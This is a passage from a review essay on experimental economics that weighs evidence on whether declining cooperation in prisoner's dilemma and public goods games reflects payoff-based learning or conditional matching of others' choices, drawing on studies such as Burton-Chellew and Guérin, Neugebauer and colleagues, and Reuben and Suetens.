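Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, first reported the pattern. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a virtual grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbors at once. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbors, 60 with neighbors reshuffled after every round, and 58 with fixed neighbors again. After each round they saw their neighbors' choices and earnings.

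The pattern was clearest in the last part. Students who had just cooperated did so again more than half the time if at least three neighbors had cooperated. Students who had just defected seldom cooperated, and they cooperated slightly less often when more of their neighbors had.

To test whether this could be chance, Grujić and colleagues moved the students to random positions on the grid a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of choices intact. The dependence on neighbors disappeared. Because those sequences didn't change, the check can't test the gap between students who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. Lasting differences between people could explain much of that gap.

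They also found that the pattern was nearly the same in the first 20 rounds as in the last 20, apart from a drop in cooperation after defection during the first part. The pattern should have faded if the students had cooperated conditionally at first and then given up, as noisy Grim players or people learning to defect would.

Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, found the moody pattern in all three of the grid experiments they compared:

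| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 240 | 169 | 625 |
| Neighbors | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounds | 25 | 47 | 52 |
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Lone defector | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Lone cooperator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual defection | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The "payoff irrelevance" in the paper's subtitle refers to the neighbors' payoffs, so it isn't evidence against payoff learning. Grujić and colleagues found no convincing sign that players copied whichever neighbor had earned the most, and they didn't test whether players learned from their own earnings. Even the claim about neighbors is in dispute, since *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports that players who could see their neighbors' earnings did imitate the more successful ones.

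The Plön experiment also had 160 players whose neighbors changed every round. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found the same moody pattern among them as among players with fixed neighbors. This fits payoff learning, since a payoff learner should react the same way whether neighbors stay or change. But in Madrid, the response after cooperating reversed when neighbors changed, which Grujić and colleagues took as evidence that players had been reciprocating. The Madrid students had already played with fixed neighbors, while the Plön players were new to the game.

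The 2012 analysis by Grujić and colleagues also found that neighbors' cooperation had no significant effect when the player's own last choice was ignored. As more neighbors cooperated, players who had just cooperated became more likely to cooperate again, while those who had just defected became less likely to cooperate, and the two effects cancelled out. A straight-line reaction function would therefore have suggested that these players hardly reacted to their neighbors.

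### Simulated players who see only their own earnings

Ezaki and colleagues then simulated 100 players who followed the Bush–Mosteller rule for 25 rounds. Each player began with an even chance of cooperating and did the opposite of what it intended 20% of the time. The players had no information about their neighbors' choices, yet their own choices showed both conditional cooperation and its moody version. Average cooperation fell for about 20 rounds and then levelled off, roughly as it does in experiments.

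The result depends on the aspiration level. It appeared when A lay between 0, the payoff of a lone cooperator, and 1, the payoff from mutual defection, as long as β wasn't too small. Players with such an aspiration are unhappy when everyone exploits them but content with any result of their own defection, so they behave somewhat like Grim. (A noisy Grim strategy without the gradual learning did not reproduce the pattern.)

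With A = 2, mutual defection pays less than a player expects, so the player tends to stop defecting when others defect too. The response to neighbors almost vanished. After rounds in which no neighbor cooperated, defectors were more likely than cooperators to cooperate next, the opposite of what people do. With A = −1, every outcome was satisfactory, and the patterns mostly disappeared too.

Other features of the simulation mattered less. Players produced much the same pattern in a single group of five as on a grid, and learners still did so when up to half the population always defected.

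The main simulations fit the Plön experiment better than the other two. In Madrid and Zaragoza, a lone cooperator and a mutual defector both earned nothing, so no aspiration level lies between their payoffs. The rule might still work there with an aspiration of exactly zero, because any cooperating neighbor would then raise p after cooperation and lower it after defection.

Applying the rule to public goods games requires an extra assumption, because a contribution of 8 tokens out of 20 is neither plain cooperation nor plain defection. Ezaki and colleagues added a cutoff above which a contribution counts as cooperative. The patterns were robust for cutoffs between 10% and 40% of the endowment, but conditional cooperation was weak at 50%. Directional learning, which needs no cutoff, didn't produce the patterns over a broad range of settings. These results show that people could display moody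 conditional cooperation without reacting to each other, but researchers have to fit the rule to real choices to find out whether people learn this way.

### Fitting the rule to people's choices

In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) studied 200 students in Hokkaido. Everyone played 20 rounds each of a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, both in groups of four, which gave 4,000 decisions per game. Half kept the same groupmates throughout a game and half got new ones every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 25 yen and could give up 15 of it so that each of the other three gained 10.

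They compared four models. In the conditional cooperation model, a player's choice depends only on how much the others cooperated in the previous round. The moody model adds the player's own last choice and an interaction between the two. The third is the Bush–Mosteller rule. The fourth, the Roth–Erev model, keeps a running score of what each option has earned and makes options with higher scores more likely. The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion, which measures how poorly the model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better:

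| | Conditional | Moody | Bush–Mosteller | Roth–Erev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed groups | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, reshuffled | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods, fixed groups | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, reshuffled | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

The moody model did best in public goods games with fixed groups, and the learning models did better in the other three cases. Horita and colleagues conclude that learning describes behavior about as accurately as moody conditional cooperation. The moody and learning models had similar average squared errors, except in the reshuffled prisoner's dilemma, where the learning models had lower errors.

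But the behavior differed from the pattern the rule was meant to explain. In the fixed-group prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated more when the others had cooperated more, whatever they themselves had just done. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again at every level of cooperation by the others, but they did not respond significantly more strongly to changes in that level. Horita and colleagues still call this moody. Under the stricter definition, in which a player's last choice changes the response to others, only the fixed-group public goods game qualified, because high contributors there responded more strongly than low contributors.

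The fitted aspiration level is a more serious problem. A player in the prisoner's dilemma earned the least, 10 yen, by cooperating while the other three defected. The intended explanation requires an aspiration level between 10 yen and the 25 yen from mutual defection, so that exploited cooperators are dissatisfied. But the best-fitting level was below 10 yen. According to the fitted model, players were therefore satisfied with every payoff, and even a cooperator exploited by all three groupmates became slightly more likely to cooperate again. The same was true in the public goods game.

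A rule that reinforces every choice is close to a model of habit. Such a model would fit well if players differed in lasting ways, because it uses a player's whole record, whereas the moody model uses only the previous round. So some of the learning models' advantage may have nothing to do with earnings. The Roth–Erev model has the same weakness, since all payoffs were positive and an option's score could grow simply because the player kept choosing it. It would be useful to compare the learning models with one in which each choice reinforces itself by the same amount whatever it earned. If the learning models fit no better, there would be little reason to think that players were learning from payoffs.

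Horita and colleagues report that simulations of the fitted learning models reproduced the patterns in their data. With an aspiration this low, the Bush–Mosteller rule lowers a defector's p by more when groupmates cooperate, because the defector then earns more. The direct effect of the last round therefore can't make cooperation after defection rise with the others' cooperation. If cooperation does rise this way, players in cooperative groups must already have had a higher p from earlier rounds.

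In the reshuffled groups, players saw before each choice what their new groupmates had done in the previous round, when most of those groupmates were in other groups. Those choices had generally not affected the player's own earnings, so someone who learns only from earnings should ignore them. Players in the prisoner's dilemma did ignore them, but in the public goods game people gave more when their new groupmates had given more (a correlation of 0.21), as the matching view predicts. Contributions were also declining across the session, which would produce some correlation by itself.

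### How fast contributions decline across 237 games

If players learn from their earnings, they should learn faster in games where the cost of contributing is easier to notice. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested this with published data from 237 public goods games and 17,940 participants. A player's earnings depend partly on their own contribution and partly on everybody else's, and in a large group the second part can hide the first. With m for the marginal per capita return and N for the size of the group, they define a player's influence as

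i = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

The numerator is what a player loses by contributing everything instead of nothing, as a share of the endowment. The term m(N − 1) is the most the others can add to the player's earnings. In the usual game with four players and a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or one third. Larger groups and higher returns both reduce it.

The researchers first checked that influence affects learning by studying 216 people who didn't know they were in a game with others. They put virtual coins into a "black box" and saw only what came out. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence is 43%, contributions fell from 46% of the endowment to 15% over 16 rounds. With groups of 12, or with a return of 0.8, influence is only about 11 or 12%, and contributions ended just above 50%.

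The published games fitted the same account. On average, contributions started at 49% of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round, and they fell faster where players had more influence. That difference remained after Burton-Chellew and West controlled for whether groups stayed together and what information players received.

Two further results are hard to explain if everyone understands the game. First, contributions generally fell faster when players could see their groupmates' earnings, although anyone who understood the rules could have worked those out from the contributions. Influence also mattered less in these games, as one would expect if players could learn by comparing themselves with others. Second, in ten games with a return above 1, where giving everything is best for both the player and the group, people began by giving only 66%. Spite could explain this low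 start, but altruism can't. Contributions then rose more, or fell less, where influence was greater.

Burton-Chellew and West also tried several models in which people care about others. If players dislike giving more than their groupmates give, neither group size nor the return should affect the decline. If players persist longer when giving does more good, the decline should be slower when the benefit is larger, whether measured per person, by the number of people who benefit or in total. None of these models fitted as well as influence did. They also tried all 14 combinations of group size, return and round number, without any theory behind them, and the best one fitted worse than influence.

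The comparison assumes that the proportions of conditional cooperators and free riders are the same at every group size and return, which may not be true. A higher return makes giving cheaper, so it could lead more people to match others' contributions, or to match them more closely. Contributions would then fall more slowly because of how players react to each other.

### What an average decline says about individuals

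Burton-Chellew and West conclude that people in general are not altruistically motivated to benefit others but learn to benefit themselves. Their data support the claim about learning better than the claim about motives. If a third of the players gradually learned to stop giving and the rest matched what they saw, contributions would fall across the whole group, and they would fall faster where learning was easier. The link between influence and decline would therefore appear even in a group made up mostly of conditional cooperators.

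The averages also can't show whether everyone gave a little less each round or some players stopped giving altogether. Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that they had only averages, and cite other experiments for individual behavior.

Other simulations have also fit the average closely. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulated matchers reproduced the decline in their sessions. For the Madrid experiment, Grujić and colleagues gave every simulated player the same average reaction. Long-run cooperation was 28% and 22% in the two fixed-neighbor parts, in line with what they had observed. But the simulated players' earnings were far too similar, and the simulation did not reproduce the players who almost always defected or almost always cooperated. Adding those types in their actual proportions brought the spread of earnings much closer to the data and changed average cooperation by no more than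 about one percentage point.

Studies that fit learning rules to individual choices differ on which rule people use. In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) found that a rule aimed at increasing personal income explained individual behavior best. Horita and colleagues found that directional learning fitted their own public goods data worse than all four of their other models, including simple conditional cooperation. They attribute most of this disagreement to method. The earlier study used regressions to test whether each rule helped predict contributions, while Horita and colleagues compared how well each complete model fitted the data.

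## Whether players respond to others' choices or to their own earnings

In the usual public goods experiment, players see both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings, which amount to almost the same information. In a group of four with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, a player who gives x while the others give y on average earns

earnings = 20 − 0.6x + 1.2y.

A player who gave 5 tokens can work out from earnings of 29 that the others gave 10 on average, or work out the earnings from that average.

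Fischbacher and Gächter's results imply a reaction function with weights of 0.57 on the player's own last contribution and 0.32 on the others' last average. Replacing the others' average with its equivalent in terms of the player's own contribution and earnings gives a rule with weights of 0.73 on the player's own last contribution and 0.27 on their last earnings. Apart from rounding, the two rules predict the same choice in every situation, so no amount of ordinary data can show which one people follow. Nonlinear learning rules can be distinguished from reaction functions in principle, but studies that fitted them to individual choices disagreed, so the better evidence comes from experiments that change what players see or whom they play with.

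### Four kinds of feedback

Burton-Chellew and Guérin had 616 people in Lausanne, mostly students, play nine rounds of this game in 154 fixed groups, and varied only the feedback. Depending on their group, players saw what its members had given, their own earnings, both or neither. No player saw a groupmate's earnings.

| Feedback after each round | Groups | Change in giving per round, in points of the endowment | Groups with a significant decline |
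| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | −1.0 | 24% |
| Others' choices | 53 | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | −3.4 | 65% |

Giving fell from 49% of the endowment to 18% when players saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only others' choices. It fell 1.5 points per round faster (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.5) when players saw both than when they saw only others' choices. This is the most informative comparison, because players who understood the game could have worked out their earnings from others' choices. Seeing both made no detectable difference compared with seeing only earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that the decline comes mainly from self-interested players learning that giving loses them money.

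They also had everyone play one round with three computer groupmates before the main game and another after it. Players knew that the computers would contribute at random and that only their own earnings were at stake. In the first of these rounds, 82% gave something, and the average contribution was 8.2 of 20 tokens (41%). In the second, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback, and it fell most among people who had seen their earnings. Pessimism about other people would have given players no reason to contribute less to random computers, so they had probably learned something about the payoffs. They didn't learn only from feedback, since people who saw none still cut their contributions to computers by 1.75 tokens, perhaps because they had time to think and reread the instructions.

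At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether someone who wants to maximize earnings in a single round should base their contribution on what the others give. The answer is no, because a player loses 0.6 on each token given whatever the others do, but only 25% got it right. This misunderstanding can't account for all the giving to computers, because 49% of those who answered correctly still gave something in the last round with computers, compared with 77% of those who answered incorrectly.

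When asked about their motives in the rounds with people, 54% of players said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 6% to make more than others, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% to help the group even at their own expense. The majority answer is evidence against widespread altruism, but players could still react strongly to others' choices, since selfish players in a fixed group may do so to keep the others giving.

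### A faster decline is not a weaker reaction

Burton-Chellew and Guérin analyzed group averages because choices within a group aren't independent. This is a sound way to measure how fast giving falls, but it discards the variation needed to estimate how each player reacts. If everyone follows the same straight-line reaction function, a and b affect the path of the group's average only through their sum. Players with a = 0.9 and b = 0, who ignore each other, therefore produce the same average path as players with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4.

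Suppose a + b is 0.9 whatever the feedback. Average giving then falls from 47% to 29% over nine rounds if the constant is 0.31 tokens, and from 49% to 18% if it is −0.11. The whole effect of showing earnings could therefore come from lowering the constant by about 0.4 tokens, with players still reacting to each other as strongly as before.

The comparison with groups that saw nothing has a similar weakness. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' choices negligible because giving didn't fall significantly faster than without feedback. But players who exactly match what others give produce no decline, however strongly they react, so this result doesn't show that players ignore others' choices. The estimate is also imprecise. Seeing others' choices sped up the decline by 0.9 points per round, nearly doubling it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.5 points slower to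 2.2 points faster.

Groups drifting apart would be a better sign of mutual reaction. If members respond to each other, some groups should move up and others down, while the members of each group become more alike. Among the groups that saw only others' choices, 17% finished higher than they started, compared with one of the 40 groups that saw only earnings. This fits mutual reaction, but a slower average decline would also leave more groups above their starting point. It would be more informative to compare the spread between these groups with the spread between groups that saw nothing, where nobody could react to anyone.

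### Individual responses under different feedback

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West compared behavioral rules for individuals under different amounts of information. They found that conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of cooperating were clearer, and that any social preferences were more antisocial than prosocial. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) summarizes this line of work and reports that players who could see their groupmates' choices showed some conditional responses, but only if they couldn't also see their groupmates' earnings. Players responded to their own earnings in all three conditions, including the black box, where they didn't know that other people were involved.

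Players do seem to react to others' choices under one kind of feedback, which the group averages could not have revealed, but the reaction disappears when the screen also shows earnings. Everyone in a group receives the same return from the project, so a player who gives 5 tokens less than a groupmate earns 5 more. Showing earnings makes this difference obvious, so a player who dislikes unequal outcomes should react at least as strongly as before. The disappearance of the reaction therefore fits poorly with inequality aversion. It fits better with the idea that people follow a norm of doing their share, since they might abandon the norm when they see how well others do by ignoring it.

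The 2022 paper also reports a new experiment in which the black box contained computers that contributed at random. Contributions fell about as fast as they did with hidden human groupmates, so payoff learning can produce a decline even when there is nobody to react to. The decline can be slow, though. With groups of 12 or a return of 0.8, people were again contributing about half of their 20 coins after 16 rounds, but those who played 40 rounds ended at about 5 or 6 coins.

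Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, made a similar comparison between the standard game and one with limited information, but drew a different conclusion. They found that simple learning could not produce the kind of dynamics that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. They also dispute the common claim that confusion necessarily makes people look more cooperative than they are. In their view, confusion and learning alone do not explain cooperation and its decline, though both may play a part.

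### An experiment that measured expectations

Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues had also varied feedback in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation* (2009), and concluded that contributions decline because players match others' contributions. In their experiment, 36 people in Bari played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with 50 tokens each and a return of 0.5 to every group member per token contributed. In every round, players also guessed their two partners' total contribution and earned more for accurate guesses. Half of the players learned their earnings and their partners' total after each round, while the other half received no feedback until the end.

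Players gave similar amounts at first, 35% of the endowment with feedback and 39% without. Over the ten rounds, giving averaged 24% with feedback and 41% without, and it declined significantly only with feedback. Most people in both conditions gave less than they expected their partners to give, by 8 to 10 points on average, and their guesses stayed too optimistic throughout.

Neugebauer and colleagues estimated individual responses, which Burton-Chellew and Guérin did not. When players received feedback, each extra token in their partners' last average contribution raised a player's guess of the partners' total by 0.57 tokens, and each extra token in that guess raised the player's own contribution by 0.34. Together, these estimates imply that each extra token in the partners' last average raised a player's contribution by about 0.19 tokens (the other-lag coefficient). For a given guess,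 the partners' last contribution had no further effect (−0.06, with a standard error of 0.11).

That is what the matching view predicts. If players were reacting to their earnings, their partners' last contribution should have mattered even with guesses held constant, because it helped determine those earnings. However, the margin of error allows a direct effect of up to about 0.15, nearly as large as the effect through guesses. Fitting a straight line is also a poor way to test learning rules in which higher earnings encourage cooperators to keep cooperating and defectors to keep defecting.

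Projection, in which people assume that others will act as they do, could also explain the link between guesses and giving. Neugebauer and colleagues reject it because average giving differed between the two conditions, but their slopes are better evidence against it. Projection should have linked guesses and giving about as closely without feedback as with it. But without feedback, people gave only 0.10 tokens more for each extra token in their guess, less than a third of the figure with feedback. However, guesses made without feedback may have been noisier, which would weaken the link, and the estimate of 0.10 failed a standard check on the method (p = 0.006). The 18 people with feedback also belonged to only six groups, although the regressions treated them as independent.

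The case against learning is the weakest part of Neugebauer and colleagues' paper. They reject learning because giving didn't decline without feedback, but that is evidence only against the idea that people learn by thinking about the game. Players can't learn from their earnings unless they see them, and only the players with feedback did. Learning from earnings therefore predicts the same difference between the conditions as matching others' contributions does.

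| | Neugebauer and colleagues | Burton-Chellew and Guérin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 36 | 616 |
| Fixed groups of | 3 | 4 |
| Feedback | Both kinds or none | Each kind alone, both or none |
| Guesses about others | Every round | Never |
| Responses estimated for | Individuals | Group averages |
| Decline per round without feedback | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Decline per round with both kinds | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |

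The two experiments agree more in their results than in their conclusions. In both, giving fell slowly, if at all, without feedback and much faster with full feedback. Only Burton-Chellew and Guérin's design can show which kind of feedback speeds up the decline, and they found that it was feedback about earnings. Their design can't show how individuals get from the last round to the next choice. Neugebauer and colleagues' design can, and they found, in a very small sample, that it happens mostly through expectations. Both findings could be right. Burton-Chellew and Guérin deliberately did not ask for guesses, because doing so might prompt some players to think about their groupmates when they otherwise wouldn't have. If so, Neugebauer and colleagues' method may have created some of the matching it measured.

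### Conditional giving to computers

Players have no reason to care about a computer's earnings. To separate social motives from confusion, *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) therefore compared the standard game with one in which each player knew that the others were computers.

*Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) used contribution tables to study how people play with computers. The 72 participants divided into the same types when playing with computers as people do when playing with other people. Those who misunderstood how to maximize their income cooperated more, and passing the standard control questions didn't guarantee understanding. Katuščák and Miklánek, in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, note that about half of the players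 in both this experiment and an earlier one by Ferraro and Vossler cooperated conditionally with computers.

Neither experiment had the same people fill in the table for both kinds of groupmate. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, did this with 845 people:

| | Human groupmates | Computer groupmates |
| --- | --- | --- |
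| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |

Only 7% of people were classed as true conditional cooperators, who gave conditionally to humans and nothing to computers. This standard is strict, because someone who matched humans exactly but entered a single token in one row of the computer table would not meet it. But the average contributions to humans and to computers don't depend on the classification, and they differ by less than a token.

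The form may encourage conditional answers because it asks for a separate contribution in each case. When Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin pre-filled the boxes with zeros, 70% of the 64 people who saw this version still changed some of them to give to computers. When they pre-filled the boxes with 20s, only one of 64 people changed them all to zero for computers.

People might also give to computers out of habit, or because they don't believe that their groupmates are computers. Burton-Chellew and his coauthors reply that these explanations would undermine the experiments with humans too, since a habit of cooperating that carries over to computers could equally carry over to strangers whom a player will never meet again. This is a fair point about motives, but it matters less for the reaction function, because a person who matches others out of habit is still responding to their choices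 and not to earnings. Players filling in a contribution table have no past earnings to respond to, so the results with computers are evidence that much conditional giving isn't concern for others, not that people ignore what others do.

### The dispute over confusion

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argued that earlier participants had too little training. They repeated the 2016 experiment with a quiz that people had to answer correctly before continuing. They then tested understanding with a new question of their own, and only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other misunderstood the game. People gave more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences drive giving to humans, and suggested that social norms may explain giving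 to computers.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of participants in the second study still failed the comprehension question from 2016, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give. The new question asked how much to contribute for the highest personal benefit if the others had given 30 tokens in total. Anyone who understands the game should get both right.

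Wang and colleagues regard the original question as not directly relevant to misunderstanding. But Strømland and colleagues identify a mistake that only the original question can detect, the belief that one's own contribution can influence what others give in the same round. The new question states what the others have given, so a player with this belief can correctly answer zero and still think that giving pays in the real game. The mistake matters here because it would lead a selfish player to give more when others seem responsive. However, the 74% is almost identical to the 75% who failed to give the right answer in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, which had no such compulsory quiz. If training barely affects the answers, they may partly reflect the question's wording. Asking for the best contribution when the others give 0, 30 and 60 tokens would be concrete and would still show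 whether people think the answer changes.

Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's types and their answers to the original question, but with 72 people they had little chance of detecting one. Strømland and colleagues cite an experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström in which about 40% of 2,042 people got a similar question wrong despite passing a quiz. Those who got it wrong differed substantially in type from the rest.

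Two members of that team, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), also responded, in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. They object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions and so couldn't show that the extra training had reduced confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström also note that people gave substantial amounts to computers even after the training. In their own test, which paid for correct answers to six questions, people were confused about what was best for the group as well as for themselves. How many were confused depended on whether the instructions described the choice as giving to the project or taking from it.

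Wang and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. They maintain that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for future experiments, but it doesn't settle how confused players were in past ones.

### Evidence that doesn't rely on comprehension questions

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and Confusion in Public Goods Games*, told some players which strategies maximize individual and group income and left others to work it out. The information had no significant effect on contribution tables, or on giving and beliefs in a repeated game. If people gave only because they didn't know that giving loses money, telling them should have reduced giving. This result is in some tension with the finding that showing earnings speeds up the decline in giving.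 Perhaps people need to experience a loss several times before they act on it. Or perhaps seeing earnings every round makes people care more about money without teaching them anything new, in which case Burton-Chellew and Guérin's central comparison would be weaker evidence about confusion than they suppose.

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, kept the payoffs the same and changed what players believed about their partners. Participants played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a different partner. Defecting earned 2 units more than cooperating, whatever the partner did.

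| Partners | Cooperation |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary players | 14.3% |
| Always cooperate, but players don't know this | 31.3% |
| Always cooperate, and players know this | 32.8% |
| Always cooperate, and players know they are bots | 17.3% |

Players who knew that their partner would cooperate faced the same payoffs whether or not they also knew that the partner was a bot, so payoff learning can't explain why cooperation was almost twice as high among those who didn't know. The comparison is imperfect because the people who knew about the bots were a separate sample and scored lower on a test of concern for others. Shen and colleagues think that playing with bots lowered the scores, but the samples may have differed from the start. Among people whom the test classed as prosocial, the gap was still large, with 48% cooperation among those who didn't know and 28% among those who did. Even so,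 players defected in about two thirds of their choices with a partner who was certain to cooperate, so full matching was far from typical.

More recent work hasn't resolved the dispute. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) surveyed 265 people in Hungary and found no significant difference between the answers of those who passed both comprehension questions and those who failed at least one. But nobody earned money from their answers, so mistakes cost them nothing. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) write in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there is still no consensus. They analyzed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people and grouped players by the pattern of their own and their groupmates' contributions over time. They classified 21.4% of players as "Switchers", who often moved back and forth between cooperating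 and defecting. Earlier researchers had tended to label such players confused or leave them in a residual group. Hausladen and colleagues see a coherent pattern of exploration, but players could explore either to find out what pays or to find out how others respond.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The missing evidence is an estimate of how players respond to others' choices while their earnings stay the same, and the reverse. Ordinary games can't provide it, because a player's earnings follow exactly from the contributions. An experimenter could break the link by adding a random amount z to each player's earnings:

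earnings = 20 − 0.6x + 1.2y + z.

Players would see the others' contributions and their own total earnings, but not z separately. Earnings would rise by 6 if the others' average contribution rose by 5 tokens or if z rose from 0 to 6. Players who respond only to earnings should change their next contribution by the same amount in both cases, while those who respond only to others' choices should change it only in the first. The researcher would have to estimate the response to z separately for players who had just raised their contributions and those who had just cut them, because directional learning would move the two groups' contributions in opposite directions.

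The others' contributions should also be random, as in other designs that identify a causal reaction. The experimenter could draw them from the records of earlier participants, who would receive the resulting earnings but couldn't respond, so players would have no reason to give in order to influence them. Other players would face the same sequences of contributions from computers. If players reacted to others' contributions only when real people stood to gain, and z made no difference, the matching view would have strong support and confusion could not explain the reaction. If they reacted equally to people and computers but ignored z, the likely cause would be habit or a mistaken belief about the game. If z changed their contributions as much as an equally valuable change in others' contributions did, most apparent conditional cooperation would be a response to earnings.

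## Whether the reaction survives when there is no shared future

Behavior in the last round of a match distinguishes between the explanations. Someone who reacts in order to influence later rounds has no reason to react in the last round, while someone who wants to match others, repeats what worked before, or acts out of habit should react as before.

Cooperation usually collapses in the last round. Players may no longer be willing to match a partner's cooperation, or they may be willing but expect the partner to defect. Aoyagi and colleagues found that players' expectations were generally accurate and anticipated changes in behavior, both in open-ended matches and in matches with a known end. A good test therefore has to remove future rounds while telling the player what the partner is doing.

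### Separate choices for the last round

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, ran such a test at Tilburg University. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first and the other responded, and the match then continued with probability 0.6. Both players chose before they knew whether the round was the last. The first mover made one choice in case it was and another in case it wasn't. The second mover made four choices, responding to both cooperation and defection in each case. The computer then applied the choices that matched the actual situation.

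Second movers know the first mover's choice when they respond, so guesses about the first mover can't affect what they do in the last round. Those who return cooperation only when the match continues do so for the sake of later rounds, but those who also return it in the last round must have some other reason.

Mutual cooperation paid each player 22 points and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector earned 33 and a lone cooperator 10. With these payoffs, selfish players who know each other to be selfish can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.61. Reuben and Suetens set δ just below this threshold to imitate games with a known end. A selfish second mover could still gain by cooperating for a while if some first movers were genuine reciprocators. Under simplifying assumptions, 2.8% of first movers would be enough.

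The 30 second movers in the main treatment chose as follows:

| Second mover's strategy | If the match continues | If the round is the last | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copy the first mover | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
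| Other | | | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative choices and strong reciprocity for 14%. But these shares don't directly measure the reaction, which is how much more often second movers cooperate after the first mover cooperates than after the first mover defects. Some people who reciprocated in the last round are counted in the "other" row.

Reuben and Suetens also ran two control treatments, each with 30 pairs, to test whether asking for so many choices changed behavior. In one, players learned before each round whether it was the last. In the other, second movers also saw the first mover's choice before making their own, as in ordinary play.

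| Second movers' cooperation | Main treatment | Told if the round is last | Ordinary play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match continues, after cooperation | 48% | 52% | 54% |
| Match continues, after defection | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Reaction, in points | 36 | 45 | 46 |
| Last round, after cooperation | 21% | 27% | 13% |
| Last round, after defection | 6% | 17% | 14% |
| Reaction, in points | 15 | 10 | −1 |

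About two fifths of the reaction remained in the main treatment, less than a quarter in the first control, and none in the second. The figure for the second control is very uncertain because only eight first movers in that treatment cooperated in a last round.

Even the 15-point last-round reaction in the main treatment probably overstates people's wish to reciprocate. In 5.6% of cases, second movers chose to defect whatever the first mover did while the match continued, but to return cooperation in the last round. This looks like a mistake, since it makes little sense for either a selfish player or a reciprocator. Without these cases, the last-round reaction would be about 9 points, a quarter of the reaction when the match continued.

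First movers reacted to the previous round, as players do in most repeated games. When the match continued, they cooperated 79% of the time if the second mover had just cooperated and 28% if not. In the last round, these rates were 31% and 17%, a difference that could easily be chance. Pessimism could explain this fall, because first movers had to guess how their partner would answer. Pessimism would have been justified, since given second movers' actual last-round answers, cooperating would have earned a first mover about 12.5 points on average and defecting about 16.

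Overall, cooperation was 33 points lower in last rounds than in others. Reuben and Suetens attribute 18.6 of these points to first movers who expected defection, 13.6 to second movers who defected because no rounds remained, and less than one to second movers who responded to the first movers' extra defections. More than half of the fall came from first movers' expectations, which were correct because most second movers had been cooperating for strategic reasons.

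Each person played only one match, which lasted 2.73 rounds on average. Reuben and Suetens think experience would have made strategic cooperation more common, as it does in open-ended games. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) reached a similar conclusion with a repeated game in which players could accept a loss to benefit their partner. Most of these sacrifices were consistent with selfish, forward-looking reciprocity, although past kindness also had a subtler effect.

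### When cooperation is more profitable

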